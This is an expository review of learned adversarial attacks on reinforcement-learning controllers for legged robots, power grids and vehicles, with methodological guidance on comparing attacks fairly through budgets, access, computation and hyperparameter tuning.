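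Random pushes remain a standard test for legged robots. *Learning Robotic Policy with Imagined Transition* (2025) describes them as widely used and reports 2,000 trials on a simulated four-legged robot, each with a sudden velocity change of up to 3 m/s. A new controller survived over 300 more trials than the baseline. In *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the robot walks for five seconds and is pushed once, at a random moment, with a force of 50 to 300 newtons for a tenth of a second. The humanoid robot in *ADP* (2026) has to recover from pushes in four directions at seven strengths. These tests measure how hard a push a robot can withstand, but they show little about how it handles weaker disturbances that arrive in an unlucky order.

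### Four-legged robots

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, attacked two controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. One is a small network that uses only current readings from the robot's joints and body. The other, by Miki and colleagues, has a memory and uses a scan of the terrain ahead. The team that won the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots in tunnels and caves, used this second controller.

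The blind controller provides the direct comparison with rule-based tests. In simulation, the attacker could push the robot's body horizontally with up to 100 newtons along each axis, about a fifth of the weight of a 50 kg robot. Sideways pushes could come from one side only. Shi and colleagues also ran four standard tests within the same range of forces:

- a constant push of random strength and direction
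- a random push that changes every two seconds
- a push of maximum strength that changes direction at random every two seconds
- a single random impact lasting 0.2 seconds

None of the four caused a fall in 1,000 trials, while the trained attacker made the robot fall every time.

The gap is far too large to be chance, but planning may not explain all of it. The trained attacker used the robot's state and could change its push at every control step, while the standard tests did not use the state and changed the push at most once every two seconds. A simple rule such as "push whichever way the robot is already tilting" might also have worked, but none of the four tests included a rule of that kind.

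The attacker's speed alone probably does not explain its success. To compare the attacker with people, Shi and colleagues ran a separate test on the same controller, in which they limited the attacker to five changes a second and hid the joint readings from it. The attacker and the human volunteers could also change the robot's commanded sideways and turning speeds. Against the trained attacker, the robot lasted 1.38 seconds on average. Of 100 volunteers with a background in robotics, who each had a joystick and five minutes, only three made the robot fall, and the fastest of them needed 4.0 seconds on average.

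Against the prize-winning controller, the attacker had three channels, with much tighter limits.

| Channel | What the attacker changes | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Forward and sideways speed | ±0.5 m/s |
| Commands | Turning speed | ±0.5 rad/s |
| Observations | The robot's estimate of its own roll, pitch and yaw | ±3° |
| Forces | Pushes on the feet | ±15 newtons |

Each value could change by at most a tenth of its limit per control step of 0.02 seconds, so a swing from one extreme to the other took at least 0.4 seconds. The joint sensors were off limits because their real errors are negligible. Even so, ordinary training tended to produce attackers that jump between extremes, which real errors seldom do. Shi and colleagues therefore trained the attacker's policy $\nu$ to maximise

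$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(-\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}}+r^{\text{aux}}_t\big)\Big]-\lambda\prod_i\|W_i\|_\infty .$$

The attacker loses a point for every step on which the robot has not failed, and $r^{\text{aux}}$ rewards it for tilting the robot, shaking it or overloading its motors. In the last term, $W_i$ contains the weights of layer $i$ of the attacker's network. The product of the norms of these $W_i$ limits how sharply the attacker's output can change when its input changes slightly, so penalising this product leads to smoother attacks.

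No trained attacker using only one of the three channels made this robot fall, but attacks using any two or all three succeeded. Poor training may be the only reason the one-channel attacks failed.

Shi and colleagues then repeated the attack on the physical robot, using only false orientation readings and commands because they could not reproduce the simulated forces. With orientation errors of up to 3°, the robot lost its balance on flat ground, as it had in simulation. When they scaled the errors down to 2°, it stayed up both in simulation and on hardware. An attacker trained for the smaller range might have found a different sequence that works, so this result doesn't make 2° a safe limit. The hardware evidence consists of snapshots and joint movements, with no success rate.

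### How the attacker's reward changes what it finds

Shi and colleagues also tried the usual reward for a learned attack, the negative of the controller's own reward, but the robot did not fall. After a fall, the controller's reward is zero, whereas a robot that keeps stumbling continues to collect penalties. Minimizing the controller's return therefore gives the attacker an incentive to keep the robot upright. Since the attack with the lowest return can differ from the one that causes the most dangerous failure, testers concerned about falls should measure them directly.

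The extra rewards in $r^{\text{aux}}$ mainly speed up training, which converged in 240 iterations with all of them. It took 650 iterations without the rewards for tilting and shaking the robot, and 720 without the reward for overloading its motors, though the robot still fell in both cases. The attack failed without the penalty for each step the robot survived.

Each training run produced a single attack strategy. To find other weaknesses, Shi and colleagues changed the weights of the rewards. When they removed all the rewards and kept only the penalty for survival, the attacker learned to make the robot's body hit one of its front legs. With a large reward for torque, the attacker made the robot land on one foot in a posture that pushed a knee motor past its limit. A single trained attacker may therefore miss serious failures that another would find easily.

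Training a controller to withstand pushes from one side can leave it vulnerable to pushes from the other. Shi and colleagues attacked the blind controller with sideways pushes from one side, then trained it further against that attacker. When they let a new attacker push from both sides, it mostly used the side that the first attacker could not, and the robot fell again.

The benefit of planning is especially clear in one attack, where an attacker that could sense the terrain turned the robot towards the edge of some stairs, then used the stairs to make it fall. On flat ground, it attacked without turning the robot first. Like the move to state 2 in the two-state task, turning does no harm in itself. Shi and colleagues also toppled a simulated robot whose controller plans its movements with a physical model, so the problem is not confined to neural networks.

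Later work on legged robots has concentrated on where and when to attack. In *Keep on Going* (2025), the attacker learns to pick critical moments in a humanoid's movement and disturbs both its observations and its actions. The attack in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), tested on four-legged robots in simulation, combines heuristic and learned methods. A gradient step gives the direction of each change, as in FGSM, and a trained policy selects which readings get the larger changes.

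A theorem in the same paper cannot support its intended conclusion that successful attacks must be subtle. The theorem limits the sum of the changes in the probabilities of all the victim's actions, but that sum is always zero because probabilities always sum to one.

### Power grids

If a line in an electricity grid fails, its current shifts to other lines, which may overload and fail in turn. In the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, a controller has to keep a simulated grid running by changing how lines connect inside substations and by adjusting generators. Each step represents five minutes. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) attacked KAIST and PARL, their names for the controllers that won two of the competitions in 2020.

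Pan and colleagues let their attacker disconnect a line once every 50 steps, or about every four hours. It could choose from about a sixth of the lines, excluding any whose loss caused an immediate blackout. The attack changes the grid itself and leaves the controller's readings accurate. The attacker trained with PPO against a fixed controller, as in SA-RL.

They compared this attacker with two rule-based ones, one that disconnected lines at random and one that favoured lines carrying more power. The table gives the average number of steps before a blackout, out of a maximum of 864 (three days). A bus is a connection point in the grid.

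| Controller and grid | No attack | Random | Weighted random | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST, 14 buses | 813 | 343 | 322 | 160 |
| KAIST, 118 buses | 738 | 55 | 44 | 35 |
| PARL, 118 buses | 864 | 104 | 155 | 7 |

PARL survived three days without an attack and about half an hour, an average of 7 steps, against the trained attacker. Attacks had to be 50 steps apart, so the first disconnection was usually enough to make it fail.

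Against the KAIST controller on the larger grid, the trained attacker did little better than random disconnections, cutting the running time by 95% compared with 93%. In a second set of tests, the same controller ran for 44 steps under the weighted rule and 46 under the trained attacker. Pan and colleagues write that their attack greatly outperforms the baselines, which is true in two of the three cases.

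Random attacks do well here partly because the attacker has so few choices. The larger grid has 59 lines in the simulation, but the attacker chooses from about ten, so a random attacker soon hits a critical one. With so few options, a tester could also simulate the loss of each line and pick the one that overloads the others most. Pan and colleagues did not include this one-step rule, which would be a more demanding baseline than either random one.

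### Whether the weakness belongs to one controller

A trained attacker might exploit a quirk of one network that no other controller shares. Pan and colleagues checked this by training an attacker against each of three controllers for the same grid, then testing every attacker on all three. The other two controllers were NANYANG, which came third in one of the competitions, and D3QN, a simple baseline. The table again gives the number of steps before a blackout.

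| Attacker trained against | KAIST | NANYANG | D3QN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 790 | 451 | 128 |
| KAIST | 18 | 98 | 27 |
| NANYANG | 118 | 186 | 27 |
| D3QN | 444 | 409 | 25 |

The attacker trained against KAIST cut NANYANG's running time from 451 steps to 98, though it had never been trained against NANYANG. Pan and colleagues conclude that the attacker had learned which lines are critical to the grid. Their conclusion is convincing for that attacker. D3QN's results add little evidence for it, because that controller fails early even without an attack.

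The table also shows that training can produce weak attackers. NANYANG did worse against KAIST's attacker than against the one trained to harm it, so the second attacker was far from the worst case. An attacker trained against a poor substitute can even be much weaker than one that picks lines at random. KAIST ran for 444 steps against the attacker trained against D3QN, but only 55 under random disconnections. The two tables score runs slightly differently, but that can't account for such a large gap.

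Random outages are still common in tests of grid controllers. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) uses an opponent that disconnects a random line from a list and then must wait before attacking again. Such tests can be too hard to be useful. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, reports results for twelve variants of a PPO controller facing an opponent on a 14-bus grid. None completed an episode, and all survived between 4.6% and 5.0% of the steps, so a stronger attacker would not help distinguish between them.

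### Actuators and single disturbances

An attacker can also change the commands on their way to the motors. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained attackers to do this to two simulated vehicles that drive to a goal. The attacker steers the vehicle to a different goal by adding a signal to its commands, and does not need the controller's weights. This is harder than falsifying observations, because the controller still receives the vehicle's true position and corrects the course at the next step.

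Lee and colleagues argue that a gradient attack would struggle with this task because the victim's network contains no information about how to reach the attacker's goal. They tested neither a gradient attack nor a random one, so their results do not show how much better a learned attack performs than a heuristic one. They compared attackers that saw the vehicle's full state with attackers that saw only its commands and the distance to the attacker's goal.

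The less informed attackers did better. With the simpler vehicle, they reached their goal 11.1 times per episode, compared with 6.2 for the fully informed attackers. A fully informed attacker could ignore the extra readings, so the best possible one is at least as strong as any less informed attacker. The difference must therefore come from training, and more access doesn't necessarily make a learned attack stronger in practice.

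Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, compare random disturbances with ones found by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose what to try next. Each disturbance is a single small shift in the true state of a simulated machine, after which the controller carries on. The search trains no policy, so it is not a learned attack in the sense used here, but it does take the rest of the episode into account.

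The search caused more safety violations than random shifts for all 20 controllers, but the size of the advantage varied widely. Switching from random shifts to the search raised the violation rate from 1.71% to 1.97% for one Hopper controller and from 0.41% to 5.27% for another. For a model of an F-16 fighter aircraft, the rate rose from 0.01% to 2.60%. At 0.01%, a tester would need about 10,000 random trials to expect one failure.

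### Could real faults or intruders cause these failures?

The main objection to learned attackers, that they find failures that would never happen in practice, applies only weakly to the power-grid study. Power lines do fail because of storms, maintenance and accidents, and grid operators already plan for the loss of any single line. The attacker only chose which line failed and when. PARL usually collapsed after the first disconnection, so its failure did not depend on an unlikely series of events.

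The attack on the walking robot is harder to judge. Shi and colleagues compared the robot's estimate of its orientation with measurements from a motion-capture system and found errors of almost 3° on a flat indoor floor. Errors tend to be larger on slippery or uneven ground. The size of the attack is therefore realistic, and the limits on its speed and smoothness rule out the most artificial sequences. But nobody measured how often real errors coincide with changing commands in the way the attack requires. Shi and colleagues call the risk "non-negligible", but measuring the size of the errors is not enough to show this.

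Passing random tests would not rule out rare failures. A failure that occurs on average once in 1,000 trials has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 trials. The argument that real disturbances are rarely the worst possible is about how often failures occur, while a trained attacker shows only that a failure is possible.

Testers can at least base the limits on data, as Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025) did for a small uncrewed aircraft in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*. Their attacker alters the six coefficients that determine the aerodynamic forces and turning moments. They used flight data to limit how far and how fast each coefficient may change. They trained a controller against this attacker and report that it followed its path better under uncertain aerodynamics than controllers trained with random variation.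 Even limits taken from data do not guarantee a realistic attack, because limiting each coefficient separately still allows combinations that no real aircraft would show.

Xiong and colleagues had no such data for their simulated robots. For each robot, they increased the size of the shift until random shifts made every controller fail at least once. Failures of the kind they report can therefore occur without a search, but this procedure does not show that a real robot would encounter shifts of that size.

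A rule-based disturbance can be unrealistic too. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) criticises the standard rules for simulated traffic because they produce overly accommodating drivers, who make the test easy for a self-driving car. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces rule-based drivers with trained adversaries and reports a lower reward for the car under test.

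*Learning from Risk* (2025) warns that adversarial noise often makes traffic physically unrealistic. One way to check realism is to have people rate it. In *MARL-OT* (2025), volunteers gave mostly high realism ratings to scenarios from trained traffic. One exception was a car that drove so slowly that it seemed to be blocking the road on purpose. A rule meant to keep the traffic realistic had made the car slow down to avoid a collision ahead.

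More realistic disturbances do not always change the result. In *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, Huang (2026) trained drone controllers in several kinds of simulated wind and tested each controller in all of them. The type of wind made little difference, and the controller trained with simple gusts ranked first in every test. The drones were limited by how much force they could exert to correct their course. The study supports training with simple disturbances, but it included no trained attacker, so it can't show that these disturbances find the worst case.

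Whether a deliberate attack is practical depends on what access an intruder would have. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) treats the ANYmal result as a practical threat and suggests that an intruder could time an attack by watching the robot's stride on a video feed. The attacker that toppled the robot running the prize-winning controller had far more information than a video feed would provide. It received all of the controller's inputs, including its internal gait timing, and could also rewrite the orientation estimate and the commands. An intruder with that much control could cause harm in simpler ways, unless they needed to avoid detection.

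Some attacks can succeed with less access. Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a company may ship a working copy of its controller to customers, who can then query it freely. The researchers also misled a camera-steered toy robot using only a printed pattern.

The best evidence that trained attackers find relevant weaknesses is that training against them can make a controller more robust. Shi and colleagues trained the prize-winning controller further, with attackers present in 5% of the simulated runs. The robot then kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where it had quickly lost balance under the original controller. Some of that gain may come from the extra training rather than from the attackers.

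The power-grid study has a better control condition. Pan, Lee and colleagues gave one copy of the KAIST controller extra training against random disconnections and another copy extra training against the trained attacker. When they tested both with random disconnections, the copy trained on random disconnections lasted 102 steps and the copy trained against the attacker lasted 308. This suggests that the attacker exposed more than freak failures, since training against it prepared the controller for random disconnections better than training on them did.

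## Giving both attacks the same conditions

One attack can have an advantage over another that has nothing to do with training. For example, Shi and colleagues' trained attacker could react to the robot, but the standard pushes could not. A tester has to give both attacks the same limits, victim and test before calling one stronger. Whether the attacks also need the same knowledge and computing time depends on what the tester wants to find out.

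### The limits on each attack

An attack on observations can only cause actions that the victim would choose for some nearby reading, whereas an attack on motor commands can make any change within its limit. A budget of 0.05 on joint readings is therefore not comparable to a budget of 0.05 on joint forces, and an attack that does more harm through one channel may do so because its budget gives it more freedom to change the victim's actions.

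Some attack channels have no $\varepsilon$. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained attackers to control the opponent in contests between simulated humanoid robots. Attackers usually can't alter a robot's observations directly, but an opponent's movements are part of what the victim observes. The attackers reliably beat strong victims with movements that looked random and uncoordinated. This is a serious weakness in the victims, but nobody can rank the attack against MaxDiff at $\varepsilon=0.15$, because only the simulator limits how the opponent moves.

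Even within one channel, the same $\varepsilon$ can mean different things. If the victim's output is a linear function $w^\top s$ of its readings, a limit on each coordinate and a limit on the Euclidean length of the change $\delta$ allow these largest shifts:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} w^\top\delta=\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|,\qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} w^\top\delta=\varepsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

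With $d$ weights of equal size, a limit on each coordinate allows a shift $\sqrt d$ times as large as a Euclidean limit of the same value does. The factor is about 4 for Walker2d and 168 for a four-frame Atari image. Comparing the original MinQ attack, which has a Euclidean limit, with a learned attack that has a limit on each coordinate would therefore give the learned attack a large advantage.

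Many controllers also standardise their readings, subtracting the mean $\mu_i$ and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma_i$. A budget of $\varepsilon$ on the standardised reading is a budget of $\varepsilon\sigma_i$ on the raw one. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.2 radians for a joint's angle and 4 radians per second for its speed. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ on the standardised readings, the attacker can change the angle by 0.01 and the speed by 0.2. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ on the raw readings, it can change both by 0.05, which is five times as much for the angle and a quarter as much for the speed. Either attack could do more damage, depending on which reading has more effect on the victim's behaviour.

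The definition of "random noise" also varies between papers. The random attacker that Sun and colleagues used on Atari games changes every pixel value by the full $\varepsilon$ and chooses only the sign at random. The standard deviation of this noise is $\sqrt3$, or about 1.7, times that of noise drawn uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, so whether an attack is "twice as harmful as random noise" depends on which noise it is compared with.

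Both attacks also need to be allowed to interfere at the same number of steps. Suppose a learned attack falsifies all 1,000 readings in an episode and a rule like that of Lin and colleagues falsifies only 250. If the learned attack does more harm, the whole difference may be due to the 750 extra false readings rather than to planning. Any limit the threat model sets on how fast a disturbance may change also has to apply to both attacks.

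### The victim and the test

An attack can change the behavior of a victim that samples its actions without affecting one that always takes its preferred action. If an attack lowers the probability of the preferred action from 0.9 to 0.6, a victim that samples will do something else at 40% of steps instead of 10%, but a victim that always takes the preferred action will behave as before. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the DQNs and the robot controllers took their preferred action, while the A2C controllers sampled. MinBest's results on the DQN and A2C Atari controllers are therefore hard to compare, even for the same game.

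A victim controller may still change after its weights are frozen. If it keeps updating the means and standard deviations it uses to standardise its readings, the false readings will gradually change them. When a tester runs two attacks one after the other, the second could then be tested on a controller that the first has altered.

Victim controllers with the same label can differ in other ways. When Sun and colleagues attacked hardened Atari controllers from earlier work, they had to use simpler versions of the games, which showed the controller one frame at a time instead of four. For one family of controllers, the games also allowed only six actions instead of 18. Sun and colleagues note that both simplifications make it easier to train a robust controller.

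The way researchers choose a victim can also favour one attack. Andam and colleagues trained many controllers with each defence, tried 40 Robust SARSA attackers on the promising ones, and dropped the controllers that did badly. They therefore selected the controllers in their final comparison for resistance to Robust SARSA, but not to SA-RL or PA-AD. This should make Robust SARSA look weaker than it is, yet it still did the most harm to 13 of the 24 controllers.

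An attack can do badly in a comparison because it was designed for a goal other than the one being measured. Shi and colleagues' robot stayed upright when the attacker minimised the robot's reward, so an attacker trained to lower return may look useless if the comparison counts falls, and one trained to cause falls may look mediocre if it measures return. Smaller mismatches are easy to overlook. The DQNs that Sun and colleagues attacked had learned from rewards limited to the range from −1 to 1, so their critics give a gain of 100 points the same value as a gain of 1,000. MinQ relies on those critics, but its results are given as full game scores. This mismatch is not always serious, since MinQ was still the strongest one-step attack on the DQN that plays RoadRunner.

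Finally, both attacks should be tested from the same starting positions, with the same time limit and over enough episodes. Nakanishi and colleagues ran 20 episodes per attack. Their ordinary SAC controller for Walker2d had an average return of 2,732 under Robust SARSA and 2,143 under SAC-trained SA-RL, but the returns varied so much that the standard error of this 589-point difference is about 820. With 1,000 episodes per attack it would be about 116, small enough to show which attack did more harm. Figures taken from earlier papers may also come from different episodes. For example, Sun and colleagues list a return of 1,086 under SA-RL for Walker2d, which they elsewhere attribute to Zhang and colleagues. They attacked the same controller as Zhang and colleagues, but possibly not in the same episodes.

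### What each attacker knows

PA-AD, MinBest and MaxDiff need the victim's weights, but SA-RL does not. A fair test need not equalise this access, because the worst-case return is a minimum over every permitted way of falsifying the readings, and that set is the same whether or not the attacker has the weights. Access only affects how close an attacker gets to the minimum. Developers who test their own controller have the weights anyway and should use whichever attack gets closest. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, call this access a defender's advantage, because developers usually have it and attackers usually don't.

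One study measured how much access to the victim's network helps an attacker in a football video game, where each network controls a team of 11 players. The attackers trained against 20 fixed victims for 50 million steps. Some saw only the state of the game. Others also saw the victim's action probabilities and its estimate of its future reward, or the activations in the last layer of its network, or all of these. The attackers that saw the activations did as well after 5 million steps as those without access did after 50 million, and they were still ahead at the end of training.

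The victim computes its activations from the same game state that the attacker sees, so the extra access to them only made a strong attack easier to learn. These attackers acted by playing as the victim's opponent, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to attacks that use false observations.

Newer results for false observations give less support to the idea that more access makes an attack stronger. Nakanishi and colleagues ran SA-RL and PA-AD on the same controllers, 39 of which have full results. With attackers trained using SAC, PA-AD did more harm to 22 controllers and SA-RL to 17. With PPO, SA-RL did more harm to 27 and PA-AD to 12. Andam and colleagues also used PPO, and SA-RL did more harm to 15 of their 24 controllers, although they trained more than twice as many PA-AD attackers. Many of these gaps are small. The comparison also mixes access with method, because PA-AD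 uses the controller's weights in one particular, approximate way, whereas Casper and colleagues changed only what the attacker could see. Still, as with Lee and colleagues' vehicles, more access did not guarantee a stronger attack.

Access to the victim's rewards matters as well as access to its weights. MaxDiff and PA-AD both have the weights, but MaxDiff never observes the rewards, while PA-AD observes millions of them during its attack. Some of PA-AD's lead over MaxDiff may come from this information rather than from planning. Robust SARSA is a better comparison in this respect because it also learns from rewards, though only from episodes without an attack.

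A test of what an outsider could do has to give the attacks the same access the outsider would have. If the outsider doesn't have the controller's weights, this means testing MinBest and PA-AD with gradients from a substitute controller.

### The same limits or the same cost

The attack that does the most harm within given limits may not be the one that does the most harm with a given amount of computation. A tester who wants the tightest bound on the worst-case return needs to compare attacks under the same limits and can ignore how much computation each one uses. Someone who has to test hundreds of controllers, or to attack a controller repeatedly while training it, needs a comparison at equal computation. A paper that reports a stronger attack should make clear which comparison it makes.

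Cost can mean several things:

| Measure | What it counts | When it matters most | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | Time steps of the simulator or machine | Physical robots and slow simulators | Computation within each step |
| Queries to the victim | Readings that the attacker submits to see the victim's response | Outsiders with limited access | Gradients and the attacker's own training |
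| Gradient evaluations | Gradient calculations through the victim's network | Large victim networks | Training the attacker's network |
| Processor hours | All computation | A laboratory's budget | Differences in hardware and code |

How much computation an attack appears to need depends on what the tester counts. SA-RL trains for millions of environment steps but never computes a gradient through the victim, so a count of gradient evaluations would put it at zero. MaxDiff needs no training, but with ten gradient steps per reading it takes 500,000 gradient evaluations to attack 50 episodes of 1,000 steps. PA-AD with a one-step actor takes only 50,000 for the same test, after 2 million in training. Sun and colleagues trained 50 PA-AD attackers and reported the strongest. PA-AD therefore uses a tenth as many gradient evaluations as MaxDiff if the tester counts only the test, and roughly 200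 times as many if the tester includes the training of all 50 attackers.

The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes Casper and colleagues' attack as requiring the training of a policy, then one forward and one backward pass through a network per attack. In the football game, the 50 million steps of training account for nearly all of the computation.

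Andam and colleagues give enough detail to compare costs properly. These are the figures for one controller:

| | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 432 | 600 | 1,296 |
| Training steps, all attackers | 374 million | 1,200 million | 2,592 million |
| Processor hours, all attackers | 172 | 275 | 935 |
| Minutes per attacker | 24 | 28 | 43 |

SA-RL and PA-AD attackers train for the same number of steps, but each PA-AD attacker takes over 50% longer. A Robust SARSA attacker trains for fewer than half as many steps as an SA-RL attacker but takes almost as long. This may be because the times include testing each attacker for 1,000 episodes, which can total a million steps.

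Robust SARSA did the most harm to 13 of the controllers and also used the fewest hours, so both questions have the same answer for those 13. The answer is less clear for the other 11, because a learned attack did the most harm but used more computation. In the 172 hours that Robust SARSA took, a tester could run only about 375 SA-RL attackers or 238 PA-AD attackers. Andam and colleagues could answer the question about computation without any new training by drawing random groups of those sizes from their existing results.

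A heuristic given as much computation as a learned attack may not be able to make good use of it. With 200 times as much computation, MaxDiff could take 2,000 gradient steps per reading, but it would still look for the largest change in the victim's output, not the most harmful one. Robust SARSA can use extra computation better, because the tester can train more critics and keep the one whose attack does the most damage.

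### Weak baselines

A learned attack looks better if the heuristic attack it is compared with is badly run. The table shows how much the choice of baseline changes the apparent gain from learning, which is the return under the baseline minus the return under the learned attack.

| Victim | Weaker baseline | Stronger baseline | Learned attack | Gain over weaker | Gain over stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
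| Seaquest, DQN | 3,820 (MinBest, one step) | 2,337 (momentum, ten steps) | 2,304 (PA-AD) | 1,516 | 33 |
| RoadRunner, A2C | 9,198 (MinBest, one step) | 5,410 (momentum, ten steps) | 2,773 (PA-AD) | 6,425 | 2,637 |
| RoadRunner, Radial DQN | 39,866 (MinQ) | 9,808 (MinBest) | 1,366 (PA-AD) | 38,500 | 8,442 |
| Hopper, ordinary PPO | 3,569 (guided by $V$) | 1,360 (Robust SARSA) | 871 (SA-RL) | 2,698 | 489 |

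The Atari results come from Sun and colleagues, who included both baselines in each case, and the Hopper results come from Nakanishi and colleagues. Against the Seaquest DQN, PA-AD's lead over MinBest nearly disappears when MinBest takes ten steps with momentum instead of one step. PA-AD's actor took only one gradient step in this test, so more steps might have made it stronger too.

Sun and colleagues gave every attack 30 gradient steps when they tested hardened Atari controllers. In ten tests, PA-AD beat the best heuristic by more than two standard errors only once, against the Radial DQN in the table. Its lead there is too large to be chance, and the number of gradient steps cannot explain it. In the other nine tests, the equal number of steps may have reduced PA-AD's lead, but the controllers' defences may also have left few weaknesses for any attack to exploit.

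The same Radial controller shows why one heuristic is not enough. It earned a reward of 39,102 without an attack, 23,766 under random noise and 39,866 under MinQ, a gradient attack. A gradient attack that does less harm than noise has failed, either because its search got stuck or because its critic was misleading. Random restarts can fix a stuck search, but five restarts of ten steps each require 50 gradient evaluations per reading.

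More searching will not make up for an inaccurate critic. An untrained critic rates actions arbitrarily, so the sensor reading that leads the controller to the lowest-rated action may do little harm. A paper that uses MinQ or Robust SARSA as a baseline should therefore report how long the critic was trained and on what data.

### Checking a published comparison

The table below applies these checks to Sun and colleagues' attacks on ordinary DQNs, in which PA-AD gave the lowest score in all seven games. The number of attackers each method may try and the way of averaging their results need separate checks.

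| What to check | What the comparison did | Equal? |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Every attack falsified the screen image | Yes |
| Norm, size and scale of $\varepsilon$ | The same limit on each pixel for each game, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1 | Yes |
| Timing | Every attack could act at every step | Yes |
| Victim | The same frozen DQNs, which always took the highest-rated action | Yes |
| Objective | Game score, but MinQ's critic had learned from limited rewards | Mostly |
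| Test episodes | 1,000 for each attack | Yes |
| Access | Weights for every attack except SA-RL and random noise; rewards during training for SA-RL and PA-AD | No |
| Environment steps in training | 5 million frames for SA-RL and PA-AD, none for the heuristics | No |
| Gradient steps per reading | One for MinBest and PA-AD; ten for momentum, MinQ and MaxDiff; none for SA-RL | No |
| Processor hours | Reported for the robot tasks only | Unknown |
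| Question answered | Which attack did the most harm within the same limits, not for the same cost | |

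## Tuning, statistics and checks on the strongest attack

Learned attacks are very sensitive to their training settings, so testers train many attackers and report the controller's lowest return against any of them. That figure depends on the controller, but also on the number of attackers trained, the settings tried and chance.

Zhang and colleagues (2021) typically trained 100 to 200 SA-RL attackers per controller. For most controllers, the attackers' learning rates ranged from 0.3 to 3 times those used to train the controller. They write that this search "guarantees the strength of this attack". That claim is too strong, because a tenfold range of learning rates may not contain a good value.

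### How many attackers to train

Andam and colleagues examined in their paper on Advis whether settings that work against one controller also work against another. They trained PA-AD with every combination of six learning rates for the attacker's policy, six for its critic, two activation functions, three weights for the bonus for varied behaviour, and two values of PPO's threshold $c$. That makes 432 attacker configurations. They ran all of them against six defences, picked the 5% that left the lowest return for each defence (about 22 configurations), and compared these sets by their Jaccard similarity:

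$$\mathrm{Jac}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

The Jaccard index is the number of configurations in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. It ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. Two sets of 22 that share 11 members score 11/33, or a third, and two sets drawn at random would score about 0.03. Andam and colleagues found low similarity across the six defences and conclude that a tester has to tune the attack separately for each defence.

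The advice is sound, but the low similarity is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Chance affects training, so the best 22 configurations might change from one run to the next even against the same controller. Repeating the search against one controller with new random seeds would show how much they change, but Andam and colleagues report no such test. Near-ties also lower the similarity. No attacker took more than about 26 points from the Radial controller for HalfCheetah, so it hardly matters which configurations rank in its top 5%. Either way, a tester can't rely on settings that worked elsewhere and needs to try many.

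The 2,328 attackers per controller in their main results came from similar grids for all three attacks.

| | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of settings varied | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Configurations | 144 | 200 | 432 |
| Attackers, with three seeds each | 432 | 600 | 1,296 |

Testing six defences on one robot took about 8,292 processor hours, or nearly a year on a single processor. This total excludes the attacks run while choosing which controllers to test.

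PA-AD had three times as many attackers as Robust SARSA, which gave it more chances to find a low return. If Andam and colleagues had kept a random third of the PA-AD attackers, they would have dropped the strongest one two times out of three. Robust SARSA was still the most harmful attack more often than PA-AD, so equal numbers of attackers could only have increased its lead. PA-AD's few wins are less certain, because its extra attackers may account for some of them.

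A tester who can't run a full grid search can draw the settings at random. Andam and colleagues compared the two methods by training Robust SARSA attackers against PA-ATLA controllers, with 7, 14, 28 and 56 random configurations. None of the random searches found a stronger attack than the grid search had, but the larger ones came closer, probably because they were more likely to include a good configuration. The chance that at least one of $n$ random configurations is among the best 5% is $1-0.95^n$, which is 30% for 7 configurations, 51% for 14, 76% for 28 and 94% for 56.

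About 60 random configurations are therefore a reasonable start, provided that the strongest 5% all do similar harm. If only one configuration in a thousand makes the controller collapse, 60 random attempts have about a 6% chance of finding it. The experiment covered only Robust SARSA, which has fewer settings to tune than PA-AD.

### Adapting the attack to the controller

Researchers who attack image classifiers had already learned to tailor their attacks to the defence. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that existing attacks with default settings cannot properly test a new defence, because they were tuned against older ones. They recommend working out why the defence might stop a standard attack, then changing the attack to get around it. An attack designed with full knowledge of the defence is called an *adaptive attack*.

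Even researchers who try to adapt their attacks to a defence often fall short. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around all 13 of the defences they studied from leading conferences, yet the inventors of almost all of them had already run adaptive attacks. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. The attacks by Tramèr and colleagues were simpler than those in the original papers and stayed as close as possible to plain gradient descent with a well-chosen objective. No single strategy worked against all 13 defences, and they conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

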